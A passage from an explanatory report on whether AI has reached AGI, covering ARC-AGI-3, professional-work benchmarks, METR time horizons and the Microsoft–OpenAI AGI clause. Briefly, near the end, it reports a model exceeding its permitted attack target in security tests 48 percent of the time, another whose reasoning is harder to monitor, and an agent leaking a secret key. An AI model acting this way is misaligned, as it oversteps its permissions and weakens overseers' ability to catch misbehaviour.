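*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes a stricter way to combine the ten scores. In an ordinary average, full marks in mathematics can make up for a zero in memory. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is zero if any score is zero. A harmonic mean is stricter still. Fourati averages the results from a range of means, from the harmonic mean to the ordinary average. On this measure, GPT-5 gets 24 percent and GPT-4 gets 7 percent.

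The idea is sensible, because people use their abilities together, and someone who can't form new memories will struggle at many tasks that seem unrelated to memory. The exact figure is less trustworthy, because it depends heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with one in a million, which gives GPT-5 a score of 16 percent. Replacing it with one in a hundred would have given about 39 percent, though either value means the system has practically no long-term memory.

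Fourati also recalculated GPT-5's totals with its memory score raised from 0 to 30 percent and its other scores unchanged. The ordinary average rose by only 3 points, while the geometric mean, the stricter measure, rose to more than 50 percent. So if newer models have even a mediocre long-term memory, their geometric means could be far higher than GPT-5's.

### Games without instructions

Many tasks in Hendrycks and colleagues' framework are familiar, and AI companies can train their models on similar material. The ARC-AGI-3 games are meant to be unfamiliar to everyone. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded, describes their design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

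The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can take a few actions, such as pressing direction keys, undoing a move or clicking on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to try things, notice what changes, guess what counts as winning and make a plan. The first level is easy and teaches the basic idea, and later levels combine it with others. The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green meaning "go", so that players need only the most basic knowledge, for example that objects continue to exist and that some things can be inside others. There are 135 games, and ARC Prize keeps 110 of them private.

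Players score higher when they use fewer actions. If a typical successful human needs *h* actions to complete a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI's score for that level is (*h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup>, up to a limit slightly above the human level. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent, so trying everything until something works gets almost no credit.

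In March 2026, the best of four leading models scored 0.5 percent. The table shows later scores, according to ARC Prize's *Results* and its report on Astra.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, harness that keeps its reasoning | 99.9% |
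| September | Grok 4.7 | 10.1% |
| October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (updated version) | 5.8% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

The results page lists one score per model but not the harness used. Its score for GPT-6, 99.95 percent, is close to Astra's result in the second harness, so the November scores may come from similar conditions. The models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic score far higher than the others, so a claim about what "AI" can do on these games is true of only some of the systems people use.

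### Why the harness made such a difference

The standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness also preserved Astra's private reasoning from one action to the next and summarized the history when it became too long.

OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, and the oldest moves disappeared as the game went on. When OpenAI changed the two settings responsible, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

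People who played the games kept their memories, so the second harness gives the fairer comparison with them, but not with older models. The technology site TNW points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard harness.

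A harness can also contain too much human help. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that researchers built with a few of the public games in mind. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another. The harness that kept Astra's reasoning contained no strategies for the games, so this objection doesn't apply to it. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness.

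### Who the human players were

ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public at a center in San Francisco, according to *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. They varied in age, income, education and type of job. ARC Prize didn't select them for skill at puzzles or try to make them representative of the population. Each session lasted 90 minutes, and players earned over $100 plus $5 for every game they finished. They had one attempt at each game, which they had never seen before.

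ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games. This means that at least two people finished each one, usually out of about ten who tried, so a typical person may not be able to finish them all. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another.

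Astra reportedly needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels, but the median for each level includes only players who completed it. Only 2 of 14 people finished one of the games, so the median for its last level comes from those two. On the harder levels, Astra was therefore compared with people who were unusually good at that game.

OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games. Astra scored higher than that on the harder, private games, even in the standard harness. OpenAI has an interest in the result, and some testers may have run out of time or patience, since they attempted about nine games in 90 minutes. But Astra's margin is large in the better harness, and the evidence is strong that it learns these games more efficiently than an ordinary person.

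Running Astra on the 55 games in its test cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game, not counting bonuses.

### Why ARC Prize doesn't call this AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In a statement for OpenAI's launch of Astra, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, said the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". But ARC Prize had said when it released the games that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it maintained this position after Astra's result.

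Its main reason is that the games are small and tidy. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, every game has a definite goal, and nothing happens until the player moves. Someone learning to look after a toddler has none of these advantages. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could finish the games, but once a model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. The foundation is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself.

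Critics had made a similar complaint about the first ARC puzzles, in which the player works out a pattern from a few colored grids. The computer scientist Ben Recht told Science News, in *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, that there was nothing general about the puzzles, calling them "so specific and weird." His objection also applies to the new games, because a person could be very bad at them and still live a competent life.

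Companies may also have trained their models on similar games. ARC Prize suspects this happened with its earlier puzzles. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the puzzles' code for colors, in which 3 stands for green, although nobody had told it the code. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers made the private games different from the public ones, which makes such training less useful but doesn't rule it out. The scores alone can't show how much of the improvement between March and September came from a better general ability to learn and how much came from training on similar games.

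### Seeing

In late 2025, vision was one of AI's clearest weaknesses. Khoja and Hiscott reported that GPT-5 scored 70.8 percent on part of a test of spatial reasoning, while people averaged 88.9 percent. The model scored 59.7 percent on a test of remembering where things are in a space, also below the human average. The best models did only slightly better than guessing when judging whether events in short videos were physically possible.

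Much of this seemed to be a problem with seeing rather than reasoning. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test made of patterns, leading models did worse than most people when shown the pictures, but better than most people when given a written description of the same patterns. Enlarging an ARC puzzle without changing its logic also made performance drop sharply, which would probably not happen with a person.

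These results are more than a year old, and AI has improved quickly since. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 43.8 percent on the spatial reasoning test, and GPT-5 scored 27 points higher 15 months later. At that pace, a model would have matched the average person by about June 2026. This estimate extrapolates from only two scores, and testing GPT-6.2 on the same pictures would be much more reliable.

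In ARC-AGI-3, people saw the games as colors on a screen, but the models received each grid as text, so even a perfect score doesn't measure how well a model sees. Astra's score of 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer that AGI Society includes in its comparison, is somewhat better evidence. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that some video-generating models are beginning to learn how the physical world works.

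Claims that AI is weak at reasoning are much more outdated. Khoja and Hiscott still counted the earlier ARC puzzles as a task on which AI fell short of people. The strongest version of GPT-5 scored about 18 percent on the second set of those puzzles, while GPT-6.2 scored 95.8 percent in November 2026. GPT-5 also got no points for working out a hidden rule from feedback, a skill the newer games require a lot of. A new model would probably get nearly full marks for on-the-spot reasoning, at least when it can read the problem.

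### Knowing what it doesn't know

GPT-5 invented answers to more than 30 percent of the questions on SimpleQA, which tests whether a model can answer questions about very specific facts without searching the internet. A model can do well by declining to answer when it is unsure. Anthropic's models at the time invented answers much less often. Khoja and Hiscott thought these models were approaching the human rate and took this as a sign that ordinary engineering could solve the problem.

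So even in 2025, this weakness was partly specific to one company's models. It also matters less in practice when a model can look facts up, although Hendrycks and colleagues consider that a way of hiding the weakness. People look things up too, but most can usually tell when they need to.

### Learning over weeks

Long-term learning is the best-supported difference between AI and ordinary people. GPT-5 scored zero on it because the model didn't change after its training ended, however much people used it. It could use information from the current conversation, even a very long one, but kept none of it for the next.

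Saved notes can replace some of this. During the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra recorded object positions, the rules it had discovered and its unfinished plans in a shorthand it invented as it played. With good notes, a system could remember a shopping list for years. Hendrycks and colleagues call such substitutes "capability contortions" and predicted that relying on very long contexts would fail for tasks that build up over days or weeks.

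They may be too strict. GPT-5 lost no points for writing out its reasoning before answering, though this uses a strength in writing to make up for a weakness in logic. If a system with a notebook did everything that a person with a good memory does, it would be odd to insist that it couldn't remember.

It is harder to say whether notes are enough. After a month, a babysitter knows which child is probably lying about brushing his teeth, though she may never have put into words how she can tell. To rely on notes, a system has to recognize what will matter later, write it down, and find the note when it is needed. The ARC-AGI-3 games don't test this, because most people finish or give up within about 20 minutes and nothing carries over to the next game. The results do show that models now learn quickly within one task, which is a different ability.

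Todd's early 2026 list of missing abilities still included learning from more than about a week of experience. Khoja and Hiscott thought this was the only missing ability that required a breakthrough, and they expected one about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024. The games and the conversation test couldn't have detected such a breakthrough, so they don't show whether it has happened.

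### Physical work

Robots still struggle in places that haven't been set up for them, according to Stanford HAI. An ordinary kitchen is one example, since the floor may be wet, the drawers may stick and a pet may be in the way. Nearly everyone can load an unfamiliar dishwasher, and this gap in physical ability is the most visible difference between current AI and people.

Driving is the main exception. Companies now run self-driving cars on a large scale, and Stanford HAI calls their early safety records promising. Coping with unusual situations on the road was one of Marcus's examples of what AI could not do in 2023. But the cars and the language models are separate systems, and neither can do what the other does. AGI Society makes a similar point about mathematics. A more capable internal OpenAI model produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Astra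 then helped to formalize and verify it, so the proof doesn't show what Astra can do by itself.

Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skills out of their framework, so a system could get full marks without being able to load a dishwasher.

### Which meaning of "human-level" AI has reached

If "human-level" means reasoning about as well as an average person, the leading models have reached that level. They learn unfamiliar games with fewer actions than typical successful human players, and they read, write and do mathematics better than most adults. In a short chat, people often can't tell even an older model from a person. Someone who gives most of the weight to vision and long-term memory could still disagree, but this definition is about reasoning.

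If human-level intelligence means doing everything an average person can do, AI hasn't reached it. If physical tasks count, AI falls short because robots can't yet do all the ones an average person can. If only computer tasks count, the answer depends mostly on whether AI can learn over weeks, and perhaps on how well it handles vision. The evidence on these is weaker because the clearest test results are from GPT-5. A newer model may have closed the gap in vision, but the gap in long-term learning is more likely to remain, and either gap is enough to fail this standard.

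The third meaning, doing everything that at least one person can do, is even stricter. It includes every ordinary task, so an AI that can't learn a family's habits over a month fails this standard too, even if it can prove many theorems.

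## How current AI does on expert work

How close AI is to meeting the coworker definition depends on whether we look at knowledge tests, tests made from professional tasks, or actual workplaces.

### Knowledge and research

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 96.0 percent on GPQA Diamond, a version of the science test on which PhDs score about 80 percent in their own field. Five other recent models score between 92 and 96 percent, so AI models now outscore experts on questions like these.

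AI does worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 questions that specialists wrote on many academic subjects. Astra gets 57.2 percent when it can use tools, and Claude Fable 5.1 gets 65.0 percent. But nobody is an expert in all those subjects, so a model that misses a third of the questions may still know far more than any one person.

In mathematics, Astra scores 97.6 percent on the revised version of FrontierMath Tier 4, where OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 83.0 percent. Benchmark questions have known answers, so this score shows great skill at solving problems but doesn't show that Astra can do research. In 2026, AI also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which is evidence that AI can do research.

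OpenAI announced two smaller results along with Astra, both about the gaps between prime numbers. The first is about small gaps. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186. The other result is about unusually large gaps. Astra improved one term in a bound on their size, and nobody had improved that term for more than 80 years.

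It is harder to tell how much people directed this work. OpenAI says of the first result that Astra "helped establish" the bound, so people may have helped a good deal. Earlier work by Stadlmann and others had also made the goal clear, since any proven bound below 240 would be progress. Most PhD students start with a question from their supervisor, so working on somebody else's question can still be expert research. But universities also expect PhD students to learn which questions are worth asking, and a better bound on prime gaps is little evidence of that skill.

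AI is further behind in other sciences. Astra scores 60.3 percent on LifeSciBench and 37.1 percent on GeneBench Pro, two tests that OpenAI lists under science and health. OpenAI gives no human scores for either, so Astra could be better or worse than a typical biologist. AI has clearly improved at practical work, though. Astra scores 64.6 percent on Terminal-Bench Science, which uses tasks from researchers' own work, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.4 percent.

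### Four tests made from paid work

A professional task usually ends with a product, such as a spreadsheet, a building plan or a legal memo. In four tests, AI has to make such products. The tests differ in who wrote the tasks and who judges the results. The table draws on a comparison by Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), who created Agents' Last Exam, and on *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from a laboratory at the University of Hong Kong.

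| Test | Tasks | Who wrote them | Time a person needs | Who grades | High score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | About 200 | Industry experts | Hours to days | Human experts | 83.0% (GPT-5.4) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 | Mostly trained annotators | Median of 1.6 hours | Mostly automatic checks | 44.3% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Agents' Last Exam | 1,490, with 122 in the current public version | Experts, from projects they had finished | Hours to weeks | Mostly automatic checks | 47.5% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
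| Remote Labor Index | 240 | Clients on a freelance market | Hours to days | Human evaluators | 16.1% (Claude Fable 5) |

The percentages use two different standards of success. On GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, a model succeeds if graders think its work is at least as good as a professional's. On the other two benchmarks, it has to meet every requirement of the task.

### GDPval and the meaning of a tie

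OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations. DevStyler reports that GPT-5.4 won or tied 83.0 percent of its comparisons with human professionals, compared with 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2. The test is close to Todd's standard because it compares each model with people who do the work for a living.

The score means that graders preferred the human's work 17 percent of the time, but it doesn't show how bad the AI's work was in those cases. An employer can tolerate a dull slide presentation, but a single wrong dose in a nursing plan could do more harm than a hundred good presentations could make up for. The score also counts ties as successes, which makes sense for testing whether AI matches professionals, but not whether it outperforms them, as OpenAI's charter requires.

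Several newer models have come out since GPT-5.4. OpenAI's launch table for Astra leaves out GDPval, one of the company's own tests of economic work, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* noted. Astra would probably score higher than GPT-5.4. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test. They expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but they point out that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even very high scores would not mean that AI could take over whole professions.

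### OSWorld 2.0 and unfinished work

The tasks in OSWorld 2.0 are less tidy. In one, the AI has to submit an expense claim. It reads the company's guidelines, finds the right amounts among emails, receipts and bank records, and looks up the employee's details in an old report. A new email may arrive halfway through and change what it should claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, it should ask the user, who is played by a second AI.

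Professionals wrote few of these tasks. Trained annotators wrote about 90 percent of them after watching tutorials, reading documentation and trying out the software. Other annotators then completed each task to check that it was possible. The human comparison therefore measures how long people took rather than how often they succeeded, and nobody knows how often a skilled office worker would get every detail right on the first attempt.

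In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, finishing 20.6 percent of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 now leads with 44.3 percent on *OSWorld 2.0*, a leaderboard from Snorkel AI, which helped with the project. The leaderboard also gives partial credit, based on about 27 checkpoints per task, and Opus 5 scored 77.7 percent by that measure. If finished tasks earn full credit, the unfinished ones must have earned about 60 percent on average. An expense claim that is 60 percent right may be worth nothing to an employer, because someone still has to find out which parts are right.

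Astra's 72.6 percent on this test also includes partial credit, so it isn't the share of tasks that Astra finished. The score covers only a subset of tasks that work without the internet. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2*, which tracks scores from several sources, warns that companies have used different releases, graders and subsets. Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.1, for example, finished 41.7 percent of tasks, but Anthropic had modified them. Even at the same effort setting, two runs of Opus 5 finished 44.3 and 31.4 percent.

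According to *OSWorld 2.0*, the models of mid-2026 forgot constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work. They rarely had trouble clicking buttons or writing code. They spent less than 7 percent of their effort on noticing and fixing their own errors. No model finished any of the longest tasks, which take a person more than 163 minutes.

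Some mistakes would have worried an employer more than an unfinished task. One model uploaded a software project but published a secret access key with it. Another detected that the computer had only 398 megabytes of storage left and then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio.

Todd's standard also includes price. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt and finished roughly one task in five, so each finished task cost about $350. The work takes a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, so many companies would rather pay the person. Newer models finish more tasks, which may have changed this comparison. OpenAI says Astra needs about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

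Astra scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional work. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31.4 percent. OpenAI gives no human score for this test either, so the results show rapid progress but not how far the models are from a competent employee.

### Agents' Last Exam

More than 250 experts helped create Agents' Last Exam, and its tasks come from projects that had taken them days or weeks. The tasks cover 55 kinds of work that people do on computers. A task might be to lay out a circuit board or analyze cancer patients' survival. Sun and colleagues rejected requests such as "design a game with monsters" because nobody could check the result objectively, but they accepted reproducing a particular game because a program can compare the copy with the original.

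Many tasks have a requirement that the AI must meet before it earns any credit. For example, a program for a cutting machine scores zero if it would make the tool collide with something, however smooth the surface would have been. When a picture or video needs to be judged, another AI answers narrow yes-or-no questions about it. Sun and colleagues keep about 90 percent of the tasks private so that companies can't train their models on them.

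In the first results, from mid-2026, GPT-5.5 fully passed 24 percent of the public tasks and none of the hardest ones. Scores on the current public version, which has 122 tasks, are much higher. In late November, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 45.9 percent, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 43.4 percent and GPT-6 Astra with 42.6 percent. By December 5, according to Snorkel AI, the leaders were GPT-6.2 Astra with 47.5 percent, Claude Fable 5.2 with 46.9 percent and Qwen 4 with 46.7 percent. One task is worth 0.8 points, so these three are practically tied. Most of the improvement since mid-2026 probably comes from better models, though some may come from the change of tasks.

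A score of 47.5 percent is easy to underrate, because no single person could pass close to half of this exam. A typical lawyer could do the two legal tasks and perhaps a few of the business ones, but wouldn't know how to lay out a circuit board. The best models far exceed one expert's range of skills, but they fall short about half the time if the standard is the right specialist for each task, as Todd thinks it should be. This second comparison is inexact because Sun and colleagues didn't have another group of experts attempt the tasks, and some of those experts might have failed too.

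Such tests also cover some fields much less than others. The current version has 19 tasks each in business, computing and health, but only two each in law and education. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compares tests of AI agents with a US government database of occupations and finds that the tests contain little management or legal work, although both are highly digital and economically important. Work in these fields is also harder to grade, because the goals are often ambiguous and the effects of a decision, such as how a manager handles a dispute, may not be clear for a long time.

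Results on narrower tests vary widely. The best model on Snorkel AI's list completes 46.0 percent of tasks on a legal test and 30.5 percent on an insurance underwriting test. On MBABench 2.0, which involves building financial models in spreadsheets, the top model, Astra, scores only 15.8 percent, although it has nearly perfect scores on some of the hardest mathematics problems. The mathematics in a company's financial model is mostly arithmetic, so something else must make these tasks difficult.

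### Freelance projects

The projects in the Remote Labor Index are closer to a job, because real clients wanted the work. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, video animation and data analysis, which represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's and judge whether a client would accept the AI's version.

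When the index launched in October 2025, the best AI system succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. By July 2026, the figure was 16.1 percent (Import AI, 2026). The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* attributes this score to Claude Fable 5 and gives 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. These results predate Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may do considerably better.

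GPT-5.5 matched professionals on 6.3 percent of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, although its predecessor, GPT-5.4, had matched them on 83.0 percent of GDPval's tasks. Both tests use human judges to compare AI's work with that of paid professionals, but the kind of work differs. Much of the Remote Labor Index consists of 3D models, animation, audio and design, where the AI has to look at or listen to what it has made to find mistakes. Quoting only one of these figures can mislead readers about how much professional work AI can do.

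The freelancers were competent workers earning ordinary wages, not an elite. The Decoder puts the combined value of the projects at $144,000, or about $600 per project and at most $24 an hour. Few of the projects required anything like a PhD. AI that can help improve a famous bound on prime numbers still fails at most freelance work of this kind.

### How long a task AI can do reliably

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures AI by the length of the tasks it can do. METR pays skilled professionals, mostly in software, to do each task and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to a model's results to estimate the model's chance of success on tasks of each length. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which that chance is one-half. The horizon is the time a person would need, and the AI usually finishes several times faster.

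GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours, so there is no trustworthy figure for the strongest models. This is partly because long tasks are expensive to test on people. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that human times had been measured for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated for the rest.

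From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, more than tripling each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, calculated that it was now growing tenfold each year but predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

A 50 percent success rate is far too low for most jobs, and the horizon shrinks quickly as the required rate rises. METR's curve is logistic, so each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by the same number. If that number is 2 and a model's 50 percent horizon, *h*, is 12 hours, the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is *h*/(*h* + *t*).

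| Required success rate | Odds of success | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 12 hours |
| 67% | 2 to 1 | 6 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 3 hours |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 7 minutes |

If doubling a task's length halves a model's odds of success, raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 percent shortens the longest task it can do by three-quarters. An 80 percent success rate means odds of 4 to 1, four times even odds, so the task has to be a quarter as long. The actual drop depends on the model. If doubling the length divided the odds by 4 instead, the 80 percent horizon would be 6 hours, half the 50 percent horizon.

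Models fail more often on long tasks partly because there are more chances to make a mistake. If a 12-hour task consisted of twelve one-hour steps and one mistake ruined everything, a model would need to get each step right 94 percent of the time to succeed at the whole task half the time. Longer tasks are also more likely to include something the model can't do. In METR's results on tasks of about 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which chance mistakes alone don't explain.

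An employer would much prefer a model that always fails at the same tasks to one that fails at random. If a model can never fix a certain kind of bug, its manager can give those bugs to somebody else. But if it might fail at anything, somebody has to check all its work, and checking some tasks takes nearly as long as doing them.

METR also explains why an AI with an eight-hour horizon can't do every job with an eight-hour day. Its professionals had never seen the projects before, so the tasks compare the AI with a new hire rather than someone who has worked there for years. Most of the tasks involve software, and all have clear goals. The AI does substantially worse when people judge its work as a whole than when automatic checks do. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that in one comparison, the people who maintain software projects rejected half of the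 AI's changes that had passed the automatic tests, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions, which an experienced colleague would have known.

### Months on the job

None of these tests lasts long enough to show whether an AI gets better at a job. Each task starts afresh, so a model that has done forty expense claims is no better prepared for the next one. The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) instead gives an AI a series of connected professional assignments, so that what it learns from one can help with later ones. This is a much better test of whether an AI could work as a colleague than more separate tasks would be, because a person who had learned nothing after a month would probably lose the job.

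Companies are trying to add the missing memory through the harness. OpenAI has added an experimental feature to Codex, its coding tool, that lets Astra keep notes during long projects and search its earlier work. This should help it remember why a repair failed last week. OpenAI also says that Astra asks questions when the answer could change the result, and keeps working on other parts of the task while it waits. The models in OSWorld 2.0 lacked these abilities in mid-2026. So far, the evidence that Astra has them is mostly OpenAI's own examples.

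Employers also have to trust the people they hire. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible security tasks and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor, so a supervisor would have more trouble noticing misbehavior.

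The AI laboratories are the best place to look for AI that already works as a colleague, because they have the strongest models and do most of their work on computers. OpenAI tests its models on work from inside the company. Astra succeeded at 63.9 percent of database migration tasks (moving data from one system to another) and 40.9 percent of data science tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42.7 and 30.5 percent. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, estimated that Astra could do a project for $100 over two days that would otherwise require a person paid $200 to $1,000 a day. It concluded that OpenAI must already be automating much of its own engineering, which is a reasonable guess based on what the model can do rather than on observing people at OpenAI work.

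Better evidence comes from METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. AI must be saving a lot of skilled labor, but an excellent assistant could do that too. A laboratory that had automated the whole job should progress much more than twice as fast, unless it ran short of computing power.

The trials in which AI manages a real cafe or shop test abilities that hardly matter in a laboratory. Running a cafe doesn't require doctoral-level expertise, so an AI that fails at it is falling short as a coworker rather than as an expert. A few businesses are too small a sample to estimate reliably how often AI would succeed, but the trials last long enough for mistakes to have consequences, which a two-hour task usually doesn't.

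### Whether "expert" or "coworker" is harder

One analysis suggests that lack of expertise is still the main obstacle. Sun and colleagues examined the tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 failed in Agents' Last Exam and found that about three-quarters of the failures came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They concluded that the model lacked knowledge of the field more often than the ability to carry out a plan. For example, it would write its own quick program where a professional would have used specialized software.

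This seems to conflict with GPQA scores, but experts have two kinds of knowledge. A structural engineer can explain why a beam bends, and she also knows which program her firm uses, which settings cause trouble, and what the client will complain about. Textbooks cover the first kind well, but people mostly learn the second at work, from colleagues and their own mistakes. AI has a lot of the first kind, while the second is hard to separate from being a coworker.

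Current models meet the "expert" condition for written questions in many fields and for research in mathematics. But nobody has shown that they can hold even an ordinary office job, as Altman's median coworker would. The best models may be able to spend an afternoon keeping track of instructions and asking before they guess, but there is little evidence that they can do so for a year.

The "coworker" condition is therefore now harder for AI to meet than the "expert-level" condition, even though far more people can hold a job than earn a PhD in mathematics. An AI could meet the rest of the definition by acquiring abilities that most employed adults already have.

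AI may reach the level of an expert coworker in some professions before others. On Agents' Last Exam in mid-2026, the leading models earned 55 to 85 percent of the available credit in their best fields, including computational mathematics, but less than 25 percent in education. Software and AI research have clear goals and quick feedback, so they will probably have AI coworkers in the full sense before schools do. AI coworkers in those two fields would satisfy Aschenbrenner's definition of AGI but not the one in OpenAI's charter, because most economically valuable work is neither software nor research.

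## Who declares that AGI has arrived

Disagreements about the definition of AGI usually have no legal consequences, but for almost seven years Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI.

### An agreement that ended at AGI

In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* reports that exclusive rights to the technology would return to OpenAI once it achieved AGI. According to OpenAI's website, as quoted by Fortune (2024), OpenAI's board "determines when we've attained AGI," and Microsoft's licenses did not cover such a system.

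The clause was meant to prevent commercial exploitation or abuse of very capable AI, according to *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*. It also gave OpenAI's board a way out of the contract, or at least a threat to use in negotiations. Microsoft probably gave up little by agreeing to this in 2019, when AGI seemed remote. By 2025 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, and Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft was worried about a premature declaration of AGI.

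The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in a lawsuit. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable ...", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*. This is the charter's definition with "systems" changed to "a system". Read literally, OpenAI could not have met it by combining one model's skill at law with another's skill at driving.

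### The $100 billion condition

The companies made a further agreement in 2023 and didn't publish it. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) quotes a report by The Information, which had seen documents OpenAI gave to investors. Under this agreement, OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. The documents put those profits at about $100 billion.

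The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit condition as an addition to the work-based definition, so a system would have had to meet both. Many people instead took the condition to mean that the companies had redefined AGI as a sum of money. The condition makes more sense as protection for investors than as a theory of intelligence, because without it OpenAI's board could have declared AGI before investors had received their full return.

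A profit figure looks easier to check than a claim about most of the world's work, but the wording was still open to dispute, because a system can be able to earn money before it has earned any. Profit is also a poor sign of general ability. If several companies built equally good AI workers, competition might push prices so low that none made much money. A company could also earn $100 billion from a product that did only one thing.

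### The expert panel

On October 28, 2025, the companies took the final decision away from OpenAI's board by requiring an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). In its announcement, OpenAI did not name the experts or explain what test they would use. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asked how the panel would decide, and noted that people have repeatedly raised the standard for humanlike intelligence when machines reached it.

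Under the new agreement, Microsoft would also lose less from a declaration of AGI. It kept its rights to models and products through 2032, even if OpenAI built AGI before then, and gained the right to pursue AGI without OpenAI. But OpenAI would stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft once the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's share was about 20 percent, according to Reuters.

The heads of the two companies used very different standards. Reuters reports that late in 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't really noticed. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had dismissed such announcements as benchmark hacking and suggested measuring success by whether the world economy grew at 10 percent a year. Each man's standard suited his company, since OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft stood to lose.

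Altman's remark evidently didn't count as a formal declaration. In a joint statement on February 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that their revenue share, the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon, the same day.

### Fixed dates

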